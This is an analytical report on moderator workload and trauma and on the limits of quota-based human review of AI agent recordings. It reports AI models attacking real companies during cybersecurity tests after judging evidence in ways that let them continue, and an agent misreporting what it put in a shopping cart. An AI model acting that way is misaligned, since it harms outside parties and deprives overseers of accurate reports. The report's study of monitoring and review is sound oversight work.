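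Sofia, one of Gebrekidan's London interviewees, described deciding in seconds and then feeling anxious about whether the decision was right. Julius called the disputes over low scores, which could lead to moderators losing their jobs, "quite stressful". *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) reports that American moderators said in 2019 that constant accuracy checks put as much pressure on them as a quota. An employer that relaxed its quota but kept the same accuracy threshold would therefore remove only some of the pressure.

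The pace of work can also keep moderators from using the help available. In London, wellness sessions lower a moderator's utilisation rate, and at the hourly quota a half-hour session means reviewing 86 fewer videos. TikTok also offers therapy apps, but many moderators say they have no time for them. An employer that counts only how many people attend counselling may conclude that few need it.

Breaks can shrink too. In August 2026, 30 former Sama workers filed a new suit against Meta and Sama. Their work included labelling footage from Meta's smart glasses as well as ordinary moderation. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) describes a work schedule that one plaintiff submitted. It showed the working day growing from seven hours, with a 46-minute break and 28 minutes for wellbeing, to eight hours and 26 minutes, with a 30-minute break,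 by January 2026. The court has yet to test these claims.

### Insecure work

In April 2026, Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after losing Meta's contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). One of the 30 workers says Sama made their jobs redundant after they objected to the material they had to label. The threat of redundancy can make the other strains worse, because people who fear losing their jobs are less likely to refuse a queue of violent material. A Kenyan in the earlier case said that his first videos showed militants killing five men, and that he carried on because he didn't want to lose a job he had just started.

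TikTok's London moderators earned £23,000 to £25,000 a year, according to Gebrekidan, and one interviewee said salaries hadn't risen with inflation in more than five years. TikTok also cut the night shifts that had paid extra, even as the material got worse. Boris, an early recruit, said moderators earned the same whether they covered a traumatic market or a quiet one.

Secrecy may add to the harm. The 30 workers say Sama made them sign agreements not to discuss the job, even after they left. In the international sample, Gauthier and colleagues found that moderators who had talked to fewer people about their work had worse depression, and those with a history of trauma had worse PTSD symptoms. This is a correlation, and unwell people may talk less. Still, letting moderators describe their day to a partner or friend, without identifying users, would cost an employer little.

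None of these studies measured turnover, and it would be hard to interpret as a measure of strain. People leave because they are ill, miss a target or find something better, or because the contract moves. An employer would need to record these reasons separately and follow up with people who leave, since a survey of current staff excludes anyone the job has driven out.

### Whether strain leads to worse decisions

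None of these studies links a moderator's symptoms to the number of violations that moderator misses, but there are reasons to expect a connection. A moderator who dreads violent footage may look away, as Claudia did in Bogotá when she covered her screen. Moderators may also stop reacting after seeing too much of it. One of Gebrekidan's interviewees automatically compared each violent death with worse ones seen earlier, which could easily lead a moderator to underrate a serious video.

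The blurring experiment by Das and colleagues, however, hints that emotional strain may not reduce accuracy much. In the two groups that differed most in expected exhaustion, 51% and 18% of workers said the work would leave them emotionally drained, but the groups' accuracy was within about two percentage points. Each worker judged only nine images, so the experiment can't show how months of strain affect accuracy.

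An employer could test the short-term effect of graphic videos on detection by randomly placing known violations after either a graphic video or a harmless one, then comparing how many moderators caught in each case. Measuring the long-term effect would require matching detection rates with confidential health surveys over many months. Gauthier and colleagues suggest treating slower reactions and lower efficiency as signs of fatigue, and they want any feedback to go to the moderator, not the employer. Moderators would have good reason to insist on this if they could lose a bonus for slowing down.

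### Caps and rotation

A daily cap limits how long each moderator spends on disturbing material. It is a sensible precaution, given what is known about trauma in other jobs, but no trial supports any particular number of hours. Gauthier and colleagues recommend limits and call for studies of what happens when employers introduce them.

A cap on hours also allows very different amounts of exposure. At London's pace, a moderator watches 344 videos in two hours. If 3% are graphic, that includes about ten graphic videos, but on a specialist queue where half are graphic, it would include 172. An employer could instead cap the number of severe videos, using the software's flags to estimate severity before anyone watches. Those estimates would sometimes be wrong, so moderators would need a way to report a run of severe videos and switch queues.

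Unless the employer also reduces the total number of disturbing videos, rotation means that each moderator sees fewer of them but more moderators see some. This does less harm overall only if damage rises in certain ways with exposure, and nobody has established whether, in this work, it rises steadily or sharply beyond some point. TikTok protected its London staff by sending its most graphic videos first to countries such as Kenya, which shifted more of the harm to lower-paid workers.

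If the quota stays the same, moving moderators to a calmer queue reduces their exposure to disturbing content but not the pressure to work fast. It may add to that pressure, because they have to learn another set of rules. It is unclear whether disturbing videos are easier to bear grouped together, so that moderators can prepare for them, or scattered among harmless ones. Gauthier and colleagues suggest testing the grouping and timing.

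### Counselling

Techniques for challenging negative thoughts reduce depression in other settings. Gauthier and colleagues recommend teaching them to moderators but haven't tested this. They found that people with more negative thoughts had worse symptoms three months later, which makes those thoughts a possible target for treatment but doesn't show that a workplace session would reduce symptoms.

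The amount of counselling also matters. Das and colleagues, citing press reports, say five counsellors supported roughly 450 Facebook moderators in Austin, Texas, in 2019. If every moderator had wanted an hour a week, each counsellor would have needed to provide 90 hours a week. Sofia found the wellness sessions in London unhelpful and wanted "proper therapy". The companies in the Kenyan case say they had professionals looking after moderators' mental health, but this doesn't show how often moderators could see them or whether the moderators got better.

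### Blurring and greyscale

Changing how material looks is the only one of these measures with direct experimental evidence on both accuracy and wellbeing. Das and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker sorted nine images, of which three were sexual, three were violent or gory, and three were harmless. Different groups saw the images unblurred, with a fixed blur, or with a strong blur. Workers could partly remove the strong blur with a slider, by clicking to reveal small areas permanently, or by hovering the mouse over an area to reveal it briefly.

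| Display | Accuracy compared with unblurred images | Workers who would feel emotionally drained by the job |
|---|---|---|
| Unblurred | – | 40% |
| Medium fixed blur | 11.5 points lower | 30% |
| Strong fixed blur | 26.9 points lower | 19% |
| Strong blur with slider | 4.5 points lower | 36% |
| Strong blur, click to reveal | 1.6 points lower | 51% |
| Strong blur, hover to reveal | 0.4 points higher | 18% |

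Accuracy with the three adjustable versions did not differ significantly from accuracy with unblurred images, and no version significantly changed how long the task took. Hovering reduced average expected exhaustion, and the slider improved positive mood. None of the versions significantly changed how comfortable workers felt or the balance of their good and bad feelings during the task. Clicking apparently made the job more tiresome, so an employer can't assume that every adjustable blur will help.

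Das and colleagues recommend hovering. Their results justify a larger trial but don't rule out a modest loss of accuracy. With about 35 people per group judging nine images each, and an accuracy of 85%, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of nearly six percentage points. A drop of that size would take a moderator from 93% to below London's 90% threshold. No one in the study did the task all day, so the exhaustion figures are predictions by people who had done it for about a quarter of an hour.

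Blurring is harder to use on video. A moderator can uncover a still image one area at a time until it makes sense, but in the bar-fight clip, the knife might appear under the blur while the mouse is over someone's face. Rewinding to check would take time that the quota doesn't allow. Blurring also leaves the sound unchanged, and muting it could hide a threat or a slur.

Greyscale removes less information than blurring. In 2019, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan tested it with Google's moderators and queues, and let them restore the colour when needed. According to Das and colleagues, moderators reported more positive feelings and still flagged the most violent images effectively. Blurring irritated them, even though they could hover to see the original. Greyscale is therefore the safer default for video, with blurring and muting as options that moderators control. Facebook gave its moderators controls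 to blur images and video and mute the sound in 2019. No one has tested whether people with a quota slow down enough to use such controls.

### When most of the footage is dull

Gebrekidan's interviewees estimated that around 3% of London's videos are graphic. At that rate, a moderator who reviews 1,000 videos a day sees about 30 graphic ones, or about one every twelve minutes at 172 videos an hour. At 21 seconds each, they take up ten and a half minutes of the day. Such brief exposure can still do harm, because a moderator may remember one killing for years.

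The 3% also leaves out material that is upsetting but not graphic, and a queue can disturb people even if it contains no violent footage. Luke, a London moderator, found the racism, misogyny and hateful language most exhausting, and he believed that watching conspiracy videos had changed how he thought. Das and colleagues mention a project in which people who labelled news articles for a fairly harmless task still had nightmares.

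If the disturbing material disappeared, unwanted memories of it should become less common. The quota, the accuracy checks and the fear of redundancy would remain, because none of them depends on what the videos show. London's moderators already complain of all three, although about 97% of the videos in their queue aren't graphic. Dull footage may also strain moderators, who have to stay alert when almost nothing happens, but these studies didn't measure that.

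The data labellers and support workers in the Seattle comparison group did related jobs without the footage. Nearly a third passed the threshold for depression, half had moderate or severe physical symptoms and 38% drank at hazardous levels. Pace alone can't explain these figures, since some of the group dealt with frustrated customers and the researchers collected part of the data during the pandemic. But an employer still has little reason to assume that reviewers of dull recordings would be well.

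## How agent recordings differ from the videos moderators review

A moderator who sees a knife in a video of a bar fight can often act on that one frame. A single frame from a recording of an AI agent is rarely enough to judge what the agent did. If an agent emails a supplier, for example, the footage looks the same whether the user asked it to send the email or only to save a draft. The agent did its job in the first case and broke its instructions in the second.

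This dependence on context is the biggest obstacle to reviewing agent recordings under a quota. Most of the other differences also make quota review less effective, though a few help.

| Feature | Short videos | Agent recordings | Effect on quota review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | seconds to minutes | minutes to more than a day | worse |
| Evidence of a violation | often one frame or phrase | usually the instructions plus several steps | worse, unless one frame is enough to check a rule |
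| Prevalence | low | high for failed tasks, minute for serious violations | better for failed tasks, worse for serious violations |
| Rules | one rulebook, often revised | new instructions for every task | worse |
| Logs | few | a record of actions and their results | better |
| Who can object | uploaders and viewers | users, developers and outsiders, if they notice | worse for misses, better for false alarms |
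| Cost of a miss | grows with each viewer | the harm may precede the review, and the fault may recur | worse for a single severe act, less so for recurring faults |

### How long a run takes to judge

The shortest published review times come from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), in which twelve employees of a large technology firm decided whether a web-browsing agent had answered a question correctly. In *Counsel* (2026), annotators checked errors that an AI judge had marked in the work of customer-service and data-analysis agents. *MAADBench* (2026) gives labelling times from two earlier studies, one of which had four more people verify each label.

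| Source | Minutes per run | Videos due in that time at London's quota |
|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 6.5–8.7 | 19–25 |
| *Counsel*, customer service | about 20 | 57 |
| *Counsel*, data analysis | about 30 | 86 |
| *MAADBench*, first earlier study | 27.5 | 79 |
| *MAADBench*, second earlier study, one annotator | 35 | 100 |
| *MAADBench*, second earlier study, with all four checks | 115 | 330 |

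A commercial operation could probably work faster. Most of these annotators had to locate and classify errors, which takes longer than giving a yes-or-no verdict, and Grunde-McLaughlin's participants were thinking aloud. Reviewers could also skip the time an agent spends waiting by looking at one screenshot per step, but they would still be well over London's 21-second quota. The coding runs in *Failure as a Process* (2026) averaged about 35 steps, so even one second per step would exceed the quota. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical task takes more than 300 steps on OSWorld 2.0, a recent test of agents that operate a computer.

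Reading the text record of an agent's run instead of watching its screen can still take hours. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of agents that search the web, failed runs averaged 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens. That is roughly 49,000 words, or more than three hours of reading at 250 words a minute. The researchers therefore had an AI model suggest where the errors might be, and annotators checked each suggestion against the record.

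Length may also reduce accuracy. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) compared the verdicts of several automated judges with human verdicts on web tasks, and two of the judges agreed with people much less often as runs got longer. No comparable figures exist for human reviewers under a short time limit, because none of these studies set one.

### Failures that look like success

Hu and colleagues examined 619 failed runs by six agents and traced each failure to the step that caused it. In 78% of cases the error became apparent at least three steps later, and the median gap was 17 steps. In one run, a user asked an agent to place his usual order with a restaurant chain. The agent failed to open his order history at step 3 but carried on, and the error surfaced only at step 43, when the agent reported that it had finished. Any twenty-second clip from between those steps would probably have looked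 like normal work. The researchers built these tasks so that later steps depended on earlier ones, which may make the gaps longer than in everyday work.

People also miss failures when they have the full record. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants correctly judged 83% to 100% of the right answers but only 39% to 65% of the wrong ones, depending on how the display summarised the agent's work. Each figure for wrong answers rests on about two dozen judgements, so the differences between displays are uncertain. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps had seemed reasonable.

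The team then built a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident in the agent when they had missed an error. A manager who judged the display by handling time would have counted the gain in speed as a success and missed the other two results.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared visible and hidden failures in an experiment. Thirty-six people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes introduced a hidden defect and sometimes failed visibly. They readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident. They missed some defects because they ran only generic checks, and others because they misread evidence of the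 defect.

Reviewers on a quota would probably catch crashes and error messages. They would be much worse at catching a run that finishes without visible errors but produces the wrong result.

### Twenty seconds of a cybersecurity test

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It added a fourth in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In each test, Claude had to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

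The four incidents comprised seven runs, each lasting between 10 and 34 hours. If the screen had been recorded and a reviewer had watched 20 seconds of a run, they would have seen at most 1/1,800 of it. One run had 1,881 actions, or one every 19 to 65 seconds on average, so the reviewer would have seen about one action or none.

A reviewer who saw only one short excerpt of an agent's run could have reached different conclusions depending on when it was taken. In the run by Claude Opus 4.7 that Anthropic examined most closely, the model worked on its intended target for about the first 1,800 of 2,074 actions. It then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one in the exercise, and attacked it. If the actions were evenly spaced, about seven excerpts in eight would have shown legitimate work. In another run, an internal research model was attacking a real company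 but recognised its name near the end, declared it out of scope and stopped, so a reviewer who watched only the ending would have seen the model behaving well.

The Claude Mythos 5 run is different, because the model reached the real internet at about action 30 of 1,881. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the results it had received during the run, one at a time. The copies classified 79% of these results as probably coming from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly identified the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. A person who sees only a short excerpt might likewise notice something that a colleague would dismiss after hours of reading the model's explanations, but nobody has tested this on people.

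To see the violation, a reviewer who recognised a real system would still have had to know that Anthropic meant the exercise to be sealed off from the outside world. The task was to break into computers, and the instructions didn't list which systems the model could attack. When researchers questioned Opus 4.7 at points during its attack, it answered that the company was real 89% of the time and that it had permission 75% of the time.

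A reviewer would have had a much easier job if the screen beside the recording had read "no internet access: report any contact with an outside system". One frame could then show a violation, just as one frame can show a knife. Anthropic's wider search worked roughly this way. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the transcripts that contained them. An employer could turn other instructions into similar checks, such as "no emails sent" or "no purchases over $50". But these checks only catch violations that somebody has thought of, and Anthropic hadn't anticipated these incidents in its testing before release.

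The experts also changed their verdict when they had more time. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models had regularly written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had acted recklessly. It said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed, and that its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

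### Common failures and very rare violations

How common violations are depends on what reviewers are looking for. Failed tasks can be common, and at least 1,184 of the 1,794 coding runs in *Failure as a Process* failed. A reviewer who approved all of those runs without looking would be right at most about a third of the time. Accuracy would therefore be a much more informative measure there than in video moderation, where a reviewer who approves everything can be 99% accurate. Developers choose hard tasks for tests, though, so agents may fail much less often in everyday use.

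Serious violations, by contrast, are very rare. The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July involved six of the 141,006 runs it had reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who cleared all of those runs without watching them would have been right 99.996% of the time. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, and the second found nothing else as severe as the four known incidents, a rate of about one run in 69 million. Both rates are minimums, because software did most of the searching and could have missed cases. The original search had overlooked the group of transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

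Reviewers may also pay less attention when faults are rare. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI. One described examining a system's work at first, then becoming "mindless" once it seemed to be doing a good job. A reviewer who has watched hundreds of faultless recordings could easily do the same.

### Rules that change with the task

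TikTok's rules change often, but at any one time the same rules apply to every video in a queue. With agents, each user's instructions act as an extra set of rules, and users leave a lot unsaid. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin's team, participants had an agent work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ticket prices varied from day to day. Of the three participants who noticed, one wanted the calculation based on the average price, one on the highest price and one on weekends only. In other tasks, several participants changed their minds about what they wanted after seeing the agent's results.

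A reviewer has to guess which of these answers the user would accept, and even experts with plenty of time guess differently. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six researchers who specialised in web agents judged 1,302 runs using the screenshots, the actions and the model's reasoning. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), at least two trained annotators judged each of 106 runs on both the outcome (whether the user got what they asked for) and the process (whether the agent's steps were sound).

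Two of the studies report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 0 means that people agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 means that they always agree.

| Source | Question | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues | Did the agent succeed? | 89.3% | not reported |
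| Rosset and colleagues | Did the user get the outcome they wanted? | 79% | 0.57 |
| Rosset and colleagues | Did the agent work soundly? | 73% | 0.45 |
| *Failure as a Process* | several, including the cause of failure | not reported | 0.78–0.94 |

Rosset's annotators agreed with each other 79% of the time, which would have missed even the lowest threshold moderators have reported if an employer had scored them against each other. Lù's specialists, whose agreement was measured on one agent's runs on one set of tasks, would have fallen just short of London's 90% threshold. *Failure as a Process* reported the highest agreement, from pairs of annotators who reviewed complete runs. Both annotators in a pair started from the same AI-written draft, which probably made them agree more often.

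Two reviewers can also agree and both be wrong, as Miguel and his auditor in Phoenix were about the heroin sale. An expert on Rosset's team rechecked 30 runs that Lù's annotators had labelled successful and rejected eight. In one of the eight, the agent was supposed to open the listing whose picture showed a desktop screenshot, but it picked one showing a phone screen. The sample is small, and the expert was applying Rosset's own guidelines.

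Rosset's annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgements after reading an automated verifier's reasons, 31 of them from success to failure. Some annotators may have deferred to the software, but one described specific oversights, including a run in which the agent found the list of maps the user wanted but never gave it to them. No single frame shows that an answer is missing, so the reviewer has to remember the request and notice that the agent never fulfilled it.

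### Logs beside the picture

The clearest advantage of agent recordings over videos is that they can come with a log of the agent's actions. An agent's software can record every click, command and page request, and a reviewer can search the log for a sent email in seconds. Video moderators have little to go on besides the video and its caption.

Logs appear to help automated judges. *WebRetriever* (2026) describes a judge that examines the requests a web page sends while the agent is using it, which show whether a search filter took effect. This judge matched human verdicts on web tasks 97% of the time, compared with about 87% for the best earlier judges. But it also ran on a different AI model, so the logs may not explain the whole improvement.

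A screen recording sometimes leaves out most of an agent's work. Hu and colleagues report that leading agents tend to use typed commands when they can and may produce few or no screenshots. When the team gave an automated judge the output of the typed commands as well as the screenshots, GPT 5.5's success rate on one benchmark was 85%, compared with an official 45%. GPT 5.5 had three attempts at each task for the higher figure, so the extra evidence accounts for only part of the difference.

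A log of what the computer did is better evidence than the agent's description of it. One of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants believed an agent's record that it had put three items in a shopping cart, although the cart contained only two. Lù and colleagues found automated judges making the same kind of mistake. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, which would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. A hurried reviewer will be tempted to read the agent's summary because it is the quickest to read.

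Software can reduce the number of runs that people have to watch. In two sets of human-labelled runs, Rosset's verifier caught 92% and 99% of the failures but wrongly rejected about a third of the successes, so people would have to dismiss the false alarms, as moderators do. However, the runs all came from one small model, and the verifier checked mainly for failed tasks, not for attempts to break into other people's systems.

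### Who can object, and what a miss costs

Unlike a posted video, an agent's session has no audience to report what reviewers miss. The user may notice a parcel that never arrives but not an altered entry in a spreadsheet. Outsiders whom the agent has harmed may not know that an AI was responsible. The developer has a reason to dispute reviewers' decisions only when they find that its agent broke the rules. Violations that reviewers miss would therefore be discovered even less often than those that moderators miss.

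An outside auditor can partly fill this gap. Anthropic has given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wide access to its transcripts and staff so that it can independently investigate the four incidents.

False alarms matter less with agent recordings than on a video platform, because no uploader loses a post or income. An employer can let reviewers escalate every doubtful run if somebody has time to review it again.

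Missing a problem also has different consequences. A violent video does more harm with every viewer, so removing it late still helps. An agent has usually finished by the time anyone watches the recording, and other work may already depend on its mistake. Preventing the harm requires a check before the agent acts. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents. People could hardly monitor a 34-hour run this way.

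Human review after the event is more useful for stopping a fault from recurring. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs, and a reviewer who caught any one of them would have discovered the open internet connection. Quota review can tolerate a fairly low detection rate when the same fault recurs, but not when the agent does something severe and irreversible only once.

### Rating AI output against the clock

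Some contract workers already do timed work on AI systems, which is the nearest existing case to a quota for agent recordings. For its 2025 report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Communications Workers of America union worked with the advocacy group TechEquity to survey 160 American data workers, who train and test AI models, and interview 15. One of the workers, Kirn Gill II, rates search quality for Google products.

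Some of these workers receive an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of them said it is often too short to complete the task accurately. Of all the workers surveyed, 87% said they regularly received tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. The median wage was $15 an hour. These are workers' opinions, collected by a union, so they are better evidence of pressure than of how many mistakes it causes.

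A target for average review time would probably suit agent recordings less well than short videos, because agent runs range from a few steps to thousands. One long run could use up the time saved on dozens of short ones. An employer would need to set the target according to the number of steps, or reviewers would have a strong reason to skim the long runs.

### When output doubles

Volume can rise without making results worse, and the best evidence for this comes from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that each engineer got accepted. By April 2026 the developers had roughly doubled their output, yet the share of pull requests that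 reverted earlier changes had fallen slightly.

The number of reviewers grew by half while the company's volume of changes tripled, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. They didn't keep up by reviewing every change as carefully as before, only faster.

| | At first | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
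| Share that a person reviewed with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share that software reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The target applied to the people writing code, so the study doesn't test a reviewing quota. But it does show what can happen to review when the volume rises and the target counts only output. People looked at a smaller share of the changes and commented on fewer of them, and the company's measure of success did not reflect either decline.

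The steady revert rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Developers revert a change when it causes a serious enough problem, so reverts should have risen if carelessly reviewed changes had been constantly breaking the product. He et al. also found no sign that developers fixed bugs unusually often in the two weeks after an AI-written change.

A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. If 2% of changes are faulty and developers notice and revert half of those, the revert rate is 1%. If the share of faulty changes doubled to 4% but developers noticed and reverted only a quarter of them, the rate would still be 1%. Less human review could cause both the rise in faults and the drop in detection. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts miss defects, outages and code that is hard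 to maintain, and they don't rule out a decline in quality. Reverts per developer rose by about 40% at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, but the total number of changes rose faster.

Reverts are still a better check than anything available for most agent recordings, because people run the code, and a bad enough fault will crash the product whether or not a reviewer spotted it. An unauthorised email to a supplier doesn't cause a crash that would expose it, so if an employer doubled the quota for agent recordings and complaints stayed level, it couldn't tell whether its reviewers had kept up or had missed problems that nobody else noticed.

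## What quota review of agent recordings would find: a worked estimate

If people reviewed hour-long agent recordings at the pace of London's video moderators, they would probably find fewer than one in fifty serious problems. They would find far more in the same time if software first picked out the moments worth watching, provided it could recognise the kind of problem involved. Nobody appears to have published a trial of quota review on agent recordings, so most of the figures in this estimate are assumptions.

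### Twenty-one seconds per recording

Suppose a company has 1,000 one-hour recordings of an agent doing office work. The agent had instructions to stay out of the payroll folder. In 20 of the recordings, it opened the folder anyway and left it visible for 30 seconds. Reviewers know the rule but not where to look, so they start each recording at a random point.

| Input | Value | Measured or assumed |
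|---|---|---|
| Length of each recording | one hour | assumed |
| Recordings with a serious problem | 2%, or 20 of 1,000 | assumed |
| Time the problem is visible | 30 seconds | assumed |
| Review time per recording | 21 seconds | reported by London moderators |
| Playback speed | double | reported by London moderators |
| Problems a reviewer recognises after seeing them | 90% | assumed |
| Sound recordings a reviewer wrongly marks | 5% | assumed |
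| Problems that software flags | 70% | assumed |
| Flagged problems a reviewer recognises | 80% | assumed |

Recognition is lower for flagged problems because a flag may send the reviewer to a point slightly before or after the problem.

At double speed, 21 seconds of review covers 42 seconds of footage, or 1.2% of the recording. The reviewer sees at least part of the problem if the viewing starts less than 42 seconds before the folder opens or at any time while it is open. Those starting points span 72 seconds, so

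chance of seeing the problem = (42 + 30) ÷ 3,600 = 2%

On average, reviewers would see 0.4 of the 20 problems and recognise 0.36. In about 70% of batches like this one, they would find none. They would also wrongly flag an average of 49 of the 980 recordings without a problem.

The reviewers would also mark about one of the recordings that did contain a problem because something harmless in it looked suspicious. If a second person then watched all 50 or so marked recordings in full, that person would probably find more problems in recordings marked for something harmless than in recordings marked for the actual problem. The second viewing would take 25 hours at double speed, more than four times as long as the first review.

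These reviewers would still score about 93% for accuracy, comfortably above London's 90% threshold, because nearly all the recordings they cleared were fine.

### The same 5.8 hours spent differently

Reviewing 1,000 recordings for 21 seconds each takes 5.8 hours. In that time, a reviewer could instead watch about 12 recordings from start to finish at double speed. On average, those 12 would contain 0.23 problems, and the reviewer would recognise 0.21.

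Alternatively, software could search all 1,000 recordings and send reviewers straight to suspicious moments. It would flag 14 of the 20 problems, and reviewers would recognise about 11 of those. Reviewers would have time to check 1,000 flags at 21 seconds each, so the software could raise roughly one false flag per recording without changing this result.

| Use of 5.8 hours | Problems found, of 20 | Sound recordings wrongly marked | Reviewer time per problem found |
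|---|---|---|---|
| 21 seconds of every recording | 0.36 | 49 | 16 hours |
| About 12 random recordings in full | 0.21 | fewer than 1 | 28 hours |
| Up to 1,000 flagged moments | 11.2 | up to 49 | 31 minutes |

Watching whole recordings finds the fewest problems, but it is the best way to learn how common they are. If the reviewer picks recordings at random, the share with problems will on average match the share in the whole collection, apart from any problems the reviewer misses. But a sample of 12 recordings gives a very imprecise estimate. If the reviewer found no problems in the 12, up to 22% of the collection could still contain one. If one of the 12 had a problem, the share in the collection could be anywhere from 0.2% to 38%.

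The 11 problems found through flags give only a minimum for the total. The company could try to estimate the total from the quota results by dividing the number found by the chance of finding each one. But it doesn't know how long problems stay visible or how often reviewers recognise them, and it would need both to calculate that chance.

### Why opening every recording adds so little

The budget allows 11.7 hours of viewing at double speed, and the recordings total 1,000 hours. A quota spreads the viewing time across more recordings but doesn't increase it.

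Let *F* be the total footage watched, *n* the number of recordings opened, *d* the time a problem is visible, *L* the length of a recording and *p* the prevalence, with all times in seconds. If reviewers watch one short stretch of each recording, the average number of problems they see is

*p* × (*F* + *n·d*) ÷ *L*

In the example, the *F* part contributes 0.23 problems however reviewers divide the viewing, and the *n·d* part contributes another 0.17. The *n·d* part comes from problems already under way when the viewing starts or still under way when it stops, so it disappears when reviewers watch whole recordings.

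So the quota's small advantage comes entirely from problems that reviewers only partly see. If they had to see half of the 30 seconds to recognise the problem, the advantage would disappear. If they had to see all 30 seconds, quota reviewers would catch 0.06 problems, compared with 0.21 for those watching whole recordings.

Instead of watching continuously, a reviewer could spend the 21 seconds looking at 20 screenshots, taken three minutes apart, for about a second each. One of them would show the payroll folder a sixth of the time, so the screenshots would capture 3.3 of the 20 problems. If reviewers recognised a third of those, they would find 1.1, three times as many as by continuous viewing. However, at 250 words a minute, people read only about four words in a second, which may be enough to spot a folder name but not to judge an email.

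### What the software would have to do

Flagging finds more problems because the software has already searched the other 988 hours of footage. If it flagged 35% of problems instead of 70%, reviewers would find 5.6. Reviewers would match the quota's result even if the software flagged only 2.3% of problems, as long as it produced no more than 1,000 flags. But the software might flag none of the problems of a kind that nobody designed it to notice.

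The assumed 70% is in line with some measurements. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) reports that one AI judge detected 72.4% of 29 failed customer-service runs and another method detected 86.2%. Because every run had failed, these figures don't show how often the software would flag a sound run.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested for false alarms too, by mixing ten successful coding runs with 47 failed ones. If the judges performed equally well on the 1,000 recordings, their flags would leave reviewers with this much time for each flagged recording:

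| AI judge | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Review time per flagged recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each | 46 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 26 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 | 36 of 47 | 4 of 10 | 52 seconds |
| OpenAI o3 | 34 of 47 | 3 of 10 | 68 seconds |

The newest judges missed almost nothing, but they flagged so many successful runs that reviewers would have barely more time than under the quota. Ten successful runs are too few to measure false alarms precisely, but enough to show why a detection rate alone is not sufficient.

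A human annotator in the same study, who could read every step, found a mistake in 23 of 30 failed runs (77%) and in one of 10 successful ones. Hurried reviewers therefore probably recognise less than the assumed 90% of the problems they see.

A flag must also direct the reviewer to the right moment in the recording. Shen and colleagues repeatedly restarted the agents from different points in their failed runs to find the step where their chance of success had dropped most. The judges named that step in only seven of their 188 answers. Missing it matters little in the payroll folder case, where the reviewer needs to see the violation rather than its cause, but it matters more when an agent misreads a file early on and everything afterwards looks normal.

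Too many flags can also make the method fail. With five flags per recording, reviewers would have time to check only a fifth of the flags and would find about two problems, unless the software put the most likely problems first. Ranking can work even when the software is poor at yes-or-no decisions. Tonneau and colleagues found that no automated system could reliably separate hateful tweets from others, yet about half of the hateful tweets scored in the top 3.2%.

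A ranking that good would put ten of the 20 problems in the top 32 recordings. Reviewers could spend 11 minutes on each recording, enough to watch 22 minutes of footage, and would find about 3.4 problems even if the software didn't indicate where to look. With 16 hours, they could watch all 32 in full and find nine of the ten.

Some evidence that flagging saves time on long videos comes from capsule endoscopy, in which patients swallow a camera and doctors search the footage of the small bowel for lesions. In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, a comparison of 249 examinations, software that drew boxes around suspected lesions raised the share of lesions found from 86.4% to 98.8% and cut average reading time from 17.9 to 13.7 minutes. *AI-Assisted Double-Headed Capsule Endoscopy*, a study of 242 patients, reported a 52% cut in reading time, with the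 detection rate nearly unchanged at 95.3% instead of 96.5%.

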